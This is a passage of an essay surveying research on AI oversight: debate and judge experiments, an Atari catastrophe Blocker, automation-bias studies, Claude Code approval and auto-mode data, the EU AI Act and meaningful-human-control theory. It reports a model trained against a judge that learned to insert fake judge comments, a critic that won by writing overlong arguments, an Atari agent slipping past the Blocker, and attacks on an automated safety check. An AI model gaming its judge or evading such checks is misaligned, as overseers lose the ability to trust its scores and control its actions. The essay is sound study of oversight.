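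This requires far less reading than checking a fixed 1% of everything, but the theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the work divides into steps with definite answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether AI safety research divides this way. One step might be deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that step as much as about the whole, and Bob then points the judge to a question that nobody can settle by looking. Splitting up the work still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but that is an open question.

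Experiments with real judges give more modest results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) noted that researchers had rarely studied such biases in scalable oversight, and Carro and colleagues then tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. They recruited 507 participants online and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. For example, somebody who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to guess wrong about American policy on them in the 1970s. About half the participants started with a false general belief like this. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison condition, consultancy, they questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

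| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant, but they are a little less impressive than they look because the judges in those rows started below 50%. Ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. After a debate, individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Confidence helped somewhat in identifying reliable answers. Among judges who read debates, including those who then discussed them in groups, the most confident quarter or so were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all of these judges.

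Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, whereas simply counting votes worked well. This is evidence against the idea that a committee should talk through a hard case.

With weaker AI systems as judges, Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Of the other models they tested without first planting a belief, most showed no significant change. When three copies of the same model discussed a case as judges, the only copy with the right answer gave it up more often than the only copy with the wrong answer corrected it.

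Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with checkable answers. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairings of models and made no difference for the other two.

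Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what it had read without verifying it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a law, but developers could check for both conditions before relying on a critic. They also found that one critique provided nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, which reduces the work this form of oversight requires.

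All these judges assessed finished answers. In training, a system also learns from the judge's verdicts, so it has thousands of chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge didn't see.

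Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent. When training was 30% complete, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is the same problem as the bank's 950 bad plans, but those numbers were invented and these were measured.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer when paired with a critic that was rewarded for persuading it that the answer was wrong. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the accuracy staying near its peak. This stability matters because, on a task without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

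The critic could also cheat. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, which the judge favored. A 150-word limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless somebody restricts them. Their experiment had no human judges and covered only mathematics with checkable answers, and they expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion when no objective answer exists.

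Christiano's two problems are still open, but researchers can now measure both. The results are better for the amount of oversight needed than for its difficulty. People can train a system while looking at a tiny part of what it does. There is much less evidence that they can reliably judge work beyond their own understanding, and the best human result here is 65%.

### What the new name left out

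*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which operates beforehand or in real time, from oversight, which is a matter of governance or happens after the event. In these terms, Christiano's proposal leaves oversight to a person, who reviews a few decisions, possibly long afterwards, and gives control to software, a predictor that decides what the system may do now. This is roughly the arrangement that Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to prevent.

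Christiano's summary leaves out the law of war. It defines control by the operator's desires, but much of that law exists to stop commanders from doing what they want. A commander might want to destroy a bus full of civilians to kill one fighter on board. A good predictor would learn this from his answers, and the weapon would attack the bus without asking him. The counterfactual loop protects against a system that misunderstands its operator, but it doesn't stop the system from acting on an unlawful desire it has predicted correctly.

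Accountability is also hard to find in the later work. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips of video games, and Carro and colleagues recruited their judges online. Nobody would expect these people to answer for what a system trained on their choices did later. Even a real operator in the counterfactual loop could truthfully say they had never seen the decision in question. Whoever chose the sampling rate and accepted the predictor's error rate could be held responsible, much as a commander answers for a weapon's area and time limits. That rule might be sensible, but researchers had no reason to work it out because they don't need it to measure whether a judge was right.

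The people affected by the decisions dropped out of the discussion more gradually. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the cleaning robot could ask people in the office whether they had lost anything before it threw things out. That example still includes the owner of a lost phone, though mainly as a source of information for the robot. In the debate experiments, a wrong verdict on a mathematics problem or a supersonic aircraft harms nobody, and the score is the share of correct answers. By that measure, the bank's ten bad decisions a day count the same whether they affect ten different customers or the same customer every day.

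## Measuring whether a person who approves decisions controls them

Christiano wanted software to predict most of a person's decisions. In a more familiar arrangement, software recommends something and a person approves it. The approver may check the recommendations carefully, or may be no better than the person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. Researchers can find out which by planting errors, as in the hospital example.

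Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 50. It would be tempting to conclude that the reviewer found all the errors. These invented figures are less flattering:

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Approved | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%, and rejects 30 of the 950 sound recommendations, or 3.2%. Rejecting 50 recommendations at random would catch 2.5 errors on average, because only 5% of the recommendations are wrong. The reviewer therefore catches eight times as many errors as chance would, but still lets 30 through.

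Reviewers of very different quality can have the same approval rate, as the careful and careless clinicians did in the hospital example. The rate is 95% for this reviewer, for the one who rejects at random, and even for one who rejects 50 sound recommendations and approves every error. We can learn much from an approval rate only when it is extreme. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors, and one who rejects ten recommendations can't have caught more than ten.

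Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. If the rate rises from 95% to 99%, the system may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. To tell these apart, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between a learning system and the video game it was playing. They wanted the system to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they chose an event in each of three games and treated it as one:

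- In *Pong*, the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen.
- In *Space Invaders*, the player shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, the player loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote.

A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The system playing the game received a penalty for each blocked action. Saunders and colleagues then paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at its usual speed. Like Christiano's predictor, it was trained to stand in for human judgement, but it could also stop an action.

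Systems without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the systems caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but this did not meet the goal.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but the systems never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, this was because the system kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and about 30%. An overseer who stops supervising once a system seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes may therefore stop too early.

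*Road Runner* was harder because the system could score more by losing a life at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the system learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed because that position looked unlike its training examples. The system found this method by trial and error, without any intent to deceive.

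The human overseers had made mistakes too. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train this Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The overseers were two of the paper's authors, watching for events they had helped to define, so they were probably more attentive than most people would be.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

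time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In *Pong*, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the system attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, which works out to about 4.4 hours. But once the system had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of continuous watching, with an average of 22 hours between attempts. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that it would take at least a year. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments and suggested, among other things, calling the person only when the system approaches something dangerous or unfamiliar.

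According to the paper's acknowledgements, Future of Life Institute grant 2015-144846 supported all four authors, alongside money from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 2015 programme therefore helped pay for an experiment on human control that passes the four-part test. Saunders and colleagues called their subject "human intervention" and "human oversight".

Recent work on robots gives software more of the overseer's job. In most earlier methods, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), an operator had to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correct action. The paper's method uses a learned agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back. A person can still take over, but mostly waits for cases the software gets wrong.

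### Automation bias in identifying aircraft

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the person is willing to disagree with a machine that is usually right. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 primer on meaningful human control, later tested this willingness in an experiment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

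Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was correct.

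When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and the most experienced judge it fairly accurately.

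The switching rate has the same weakness as the approval rate. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was correct, so a rate of 16% could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence for people who did badly in the practice rounds. Among them, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But the sample included very few real experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

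Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted errors directly in a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation about half as often as the public, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct and this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

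Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that people doubt good advice more than they accept bad advice. This result looks doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper's total is 516. The public's total is similarly close to the unfiltered number. The 44% and 45% probably include many people who were right from the start. The comparison of people misled by wrong advice is safer, because they had to change their answer to be counted.

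It is less clear why the cadets did better. They had military training and some instruction in AI, but they were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right to the public's 52%. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. One promising sign is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction.

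Both experiments probably make reviewers look better than they would in practice, because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone approving recommendations usually sees the recommendation first. The experiments also couldn't measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm, because participants had no chance to revise their answer in rounds without advice.

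Accidents show that distrusting an automated system can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. A rule telling officers to overrule their computers more often might have prevented accidents like those involving the Patriot batteries but caused more like the one involving the *Vincennes*.

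Improving the machine doesn't necessarily improve the person's review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 literature review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has some reason to expect another.

### How often users of coding agents refuse

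AI coding agents provide much more data on approval, because their users may see dozens of requests in a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. It originally asked permission by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

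Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure can't establish this, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. This suggests they are willing to disagree with Claude, but they may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because they caught a mistake.

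The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have turned off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users have at some point used that mode or turned off permission requests for shell commands. If careless users are the most likely to turn off requests, the remaining approvals come from a relatively careful group.

Anthropic then tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, which an approval rate can't measure. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

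Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Actual users refuse 3% of requests, and a person who refused that share at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. The comparison is rough because the testers weren't ordinary users, but late in a session their review seems to have been little better than chance.

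The software stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that the software allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 that the software stopped alone. This would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to answer every request.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result, since it says companies that adopt the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own files. But they stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and even at three times that rate they would have missed most of them.

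Anthropic's evidence from actual use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the automated check was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action, though the later study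 suggests that such people are rare.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. This closely resembles the 2017 change from the human overseer to the Blocker, and it raises a similar concern about systems that find ways past the check. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the software that judges it so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous command. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

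Some people had already moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, or, in the terms of the arms debate, from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported from an Anthropic study of February 2026 that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. With experience, the share rose above 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%.

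Experienced users may well supervise better by ignoring routine steps and stopping the agent when something looks wrong, but an interruption rate doesn't measure whether they stopped it at the right moments. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop is probably good news, since a more capable agent needs less correction, but inattention would also have lowered it.

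### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, companies must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
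- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These are sensible conditions for oversight, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. A company could provide a clear manual, a course on automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether its reviewers catch 40% of errors or 4%. A regulator might argue that catching 4% isn't "effective" oversight, but would have no threshold in the article to cite.

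The rule is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. If two reviewers each independently caught 40% of wrong identifications, together they would catch 64%, because both would miss an error only 36% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since the second reviewer is more likely to miss an error that the first missed. The pair would also wrongly reject more sound identifications, about 6.3% if each reviewer independently rejected 3.2%.

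None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for companies to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the law and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms that both dates apply to the oversight duty.

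Verfassungsblog quotes the Act as excluding AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the law's preamble, justifies the military exclusion partly by pointing to public international law. An officer's duty to check AI-recommended targets before approving them therefore comes from the law of war, even after 2028.

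## Academic definitions: tracking, tracing and graded levels of control

A reviewer who catches 40% of errors has more control than one who catches 4%, but catch rates don't define meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the best-developed academic account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The two philosophers, both at Delft University of Technology, complained that policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of the concept and so didn't know which rules or designs it required. They built one from the philosophy of free will, where control has been debated for much longer.

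They started from *guidance control*, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in 1998 as the control people need to be morally responsible for what they do. It has two conditions. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to do something else would usually change the result. The process must also be the person's own.

An agoraphobic who can't step into the street to help somebody fails the first condition, because the phobia stops them acting on a reason they fully recognise. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons but fails the second condition, because the reasons are someone else's. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second condition, because they chose the method knowing it was random and so remain responsible for the result.

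On this theory, people can be responsible even if everything they do has ordinary causes, so giving part of a decision to a machine doesn't automatically remove responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapted both conditions accordingly.

### Tracking and tracing

The first condition became *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Following Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the system would have behaved differently if the facts or the reasons had been different, so getting things right is not enough. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because it tracked the background,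 which was snow in most of the wolf photographs, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition became *tracing*. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. This person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when the accident happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

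A person can be in the loop while both tracking and tracing fail. Suppose a person presses "fire" when a light comes on, but the light depends on a sensor that can't tell a bus from a missile launcher. The commander wants to spare buses, but this makes no difference to what the weapon hits, so tracking fails. Suppose also that the programmers know about the problem and assume officers will allow for it, while the officers accept responsibility but think the sensor is reliable. Tracing then fails too, because it requires someone who both understands the sensor's limits and accepts responsibility for the weapon's use.

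Both conditions can also hold with nobody in the loop. For example, a driverless shuttle that can't recognise pedestrians might run in a fenced lane that no pedestrian can enter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept separate lanes as a way to keep such a vehicle under control. If the engineer who approved the route knows the shuttle's limits and expects to answer for a death, the conditions plausibly hold even when the shuttle is empty, though they stop holding if somebody takes down the fence. The two philosophers left open whether future autonomous weapons could qualify in a similar way, but doubted that commanders at the time understood such weapons well enough.

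A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons and investigators know whom to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this uncomfortable consequence. For them, meaningful human control prevents gaps in responsibility but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. What AI safety researchers call misuse can therefore happen under full meaningful human control.

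One weak point in the definition is that tracking concerns the *relevant* moral reasons, so somebody has to decide whose reasons those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people could accept their theory and still disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it.

### The car that mistook a truck for the sky

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who died in 2016 because a car in autonomous mode classified a large white truck as sky. The details below are partly invented to show how the two conditions apply. The car steers and brakes by itself, and the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. The advertisements stress the car's independence, and nothing in the car checks whether the driver is paying attention.

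*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, divides the reasons a car should track into moral ones, such as respecting regulations, strategic ones, such as going home, tactical ones, such as overtaking, and operational ones, such as steering. For most of the journey, our car tracks all four kinds well. It would have braked for a dark truck, but it doesn't detect the white truck crossing the road, so the driver's reasons for stopping have no effect. Tracking fails here even though the car drove thousands of uneventful miles before the crash.

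To illustrate tracing, suppose the engineers know that the cameras struggle with pale objects against a bright sky, but rely on the driver to notice them. The driver accepts responsibility for the car but believes its advertisements. As with the sensor that confuses buses and launchers, the understanding that tracing requires is split between two parties.

Better cameras would improve tracking but wouldn't correct the driver's mistaken beliefs about the car. Honest advertising and special training would help with tracing, though the car would still fail to detect the truck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers need evidence about whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part. Tracing therefore depends partly on psychology, and a warning deep in the manual probably isn't enough.

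### Four design properties

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, tried to make the theory more useful to engineers. They proposed four properties and discussed them using two examples, automated cars and software that scores job applicants' video interviews. The last column of this table is not from their paper.

| Property | Example | Does it yield a measurement? |
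|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits on where it can and *ought* to operate, and stays within them | A car that drives itself only on motorways | Partly. Engineers can count departures from physical limits, but not easily from moral ones |
| People and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | Driver and car agree about which of them is steering | Yes, for particular facts. Researchers can compare drivers' answers with the car's log |
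| The responsible people have the ability and the authority to control the system | The car gives a warning early enough for the driver to act | Yes. Researchers can count how many drivers avoid the hazard |
| The system's actions are linked to people who know they are responsible | Records connect a crash to a design decision | Partly. Investigators can count the crashes they manage to trace, but awareness is harder to establish |

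Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues left the metrics to be defined for each application, and thought deciding how much of a property is sufficient would generally need a detailed qualitative study. They expected the moral limits in the first property to stay blurred, partly because people disagree about morality.

The third property comes closest to a testable rule. People shouldn't have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If a car gives two seconds' warning and most drivers need five, the manufacturer is giving drivers a responsibility they can't meet. The same goes for a manager who has the final say on hiring but signs whatever list the software produces.

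### Measuring control in a driving simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested the last three properties with 24 people in a driving simulator. Participants overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road while software set the speed and helped to steer. In every automated run, the software made an error, without alerting the driver, that would send the car into a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

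Each driver did four runs with each of two designs. In *shared control*, driver and software could turn the wheel at the same time and the driver felt the software's force. In *traded control*, the software steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely. Drivers reacted much sooner with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and left a somewhat larger safety margin.

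After each run, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This result has a p-value of 0.001, so it remains significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result by chance more than half the time.

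A second link was significant in the opposite direction from the one expected, since drivers who reacted more slowly felt *more* in control. This result wouldn't survive the correction, but it suggests that asking people whether they are in control is a poor way to find out. Some drivers also felt that the car understood them when its path happened to suit them, although it was only following a fixed path.

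Drivers felt responsible with both designs, apparently because the experimenters had told them to intervene. This is evidence for the awareness of responsibility, which is half of the fourth property. The study didn't measure whether an investigator could trace a crash to a particular decision. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't show that the conditions are met, and that 24 people, mostly students and academics, are too few to generalize from.

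### Testing whether a model responds to reasons

Some of the same researchers tested tracking directly in *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026). They gave a driving scene to AI models that read both pictures and text. In the scene, an automated car is stuck behind a cyclist. The opposite lane is clear, but a double solid line forbids overtaking. Most experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking anyway.

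When the instructions gave no human reasons, three versions of GPT-4.1 stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs of every set-up. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, and told the models to put avoiding physical harm first. The largest model then overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason in steps. The smallest model never overtook without the instruction to reason in steps, and overtook in at most 11 runs with it.

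This shows that the stated reasons can change the decision, but not which reason did, because the researchers always added all 13 together. The models may also have treated the list as permission to break a traffic rule. The result of 30 out of 30 is somewhat inflated, because Suryana and colleagues were looking for the set-up that best matched the experts.

In their next, more informative experiment, they kept the reasons in place, added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances. Each figure below is a probability from a statistical model fitted to the results, with one change from the baseline.

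| Change | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None: oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, passenger not in a hurry | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Following the cyclist for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Model told to explain itself in a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model was sensitive to the safety margin, as it should be. Its response to the passenger's hurry was the opposite of what the researchers expected, and the time spent behind the cyclist had no significant effect. The last row is the most worrying, because a limit on the length of the explanation isn't a reason for or against overtaking, yet it changed the odds more than anything else in the experiment. By Nozick's standard, the limit looks rather like the snow behind the wolf. Suryana and colleagues interpret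 their results more favourably, as evidence that the model responds to its context.

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) propose a measure for tracing. They imagine a robot that makes routine decisions but passes morally sensitive ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives for a victim, to a person. If the robot wrongly keeps such a decision, the person scores a hit for taking it back and a miss for failing to do so. They developed the proposal with a focus group of five experts, who thought that people's awareness of the situation and their performance could measure parts of tracing.

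Some of this work counts as technical research under the four-part test. George and colleagues specified a system, an overseer and a task, made predictions that could fail, and compared two designs. But their clearest results were about reaction times and safety margins, which engineers could have compared without the theory of meaningful human control. The ratings they derived from the theory mostly failed to match the drivers' behaviour. *CARE-Drive* depends more on the theory because it tests whether reasons change decisions, but it has no human overseer during the drive and treats the majority view of experts as the correct answer.

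The theory's influence on machine learning is unclear. Delft's research portal lists 208 citations for *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* but doesn't show how many are from papers on AI safety. It is easier to find examples of the theory borrowing from machine learning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, as one way to give a system a compatible picture of its users. They warned that it probably wouldn't be enough, because people don't plan as rationally as the method assumes.

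### AI agents and the reasons behind a request

Recent writers have applied meaningful human control to AI more broadly. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, call it more a "control philosophy" than an actionable theory. They advise matching control to risk. Software may handle routine work alone, people should supervise it when the risk is moderate, and it should only support human decisions when the risk is high. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much with an agent that takes hundreds of low-risk actions whose effects add up.

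Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, address that problem with the example of an AI secretary that answers a professor's messages and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, she might as well do the work herself.

Suppose the secretary receives 40 meeting requests in one week, 10 of them from students. It declines eight of the students' requests and six of the other 30. Each refusal has a good explanation, since students tend to write at short notice, when the time has already gone to somebody else. But the professor cares a great deal about supervising students and would be dismayed by the pattern.

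The secretary has tracked the professor's *proximal* reasons, which concern the action at hand, but not her *distal* ones, such as her plans, values and professional commitments. Baum and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. It raises a serious objection to any test of tracking that looks at one decision at a time, and to Christiano's counterfactual oversight. If the secretary sent the professor a random sample of its refusals, she might approve every one, and a system that predicted her answers perfectly would keep turning the students away.

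Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent write a "normative agenda" before it starts. The agenda would state the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the wider considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would inspect the results afterwards and revise the agenda. She would also have to answer for what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

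Their account is philosophical, but it suggests an experiment. They say an agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes, so researchers could give the secretary the same 40 requests with and without a line about the importance of students, and see whether refusals fall from eight to two or stay at eight. They could also check that the number stays the same when only the wording of the agenda changes. GPT-4.1 failed this kind of check when its explanations were shortened.

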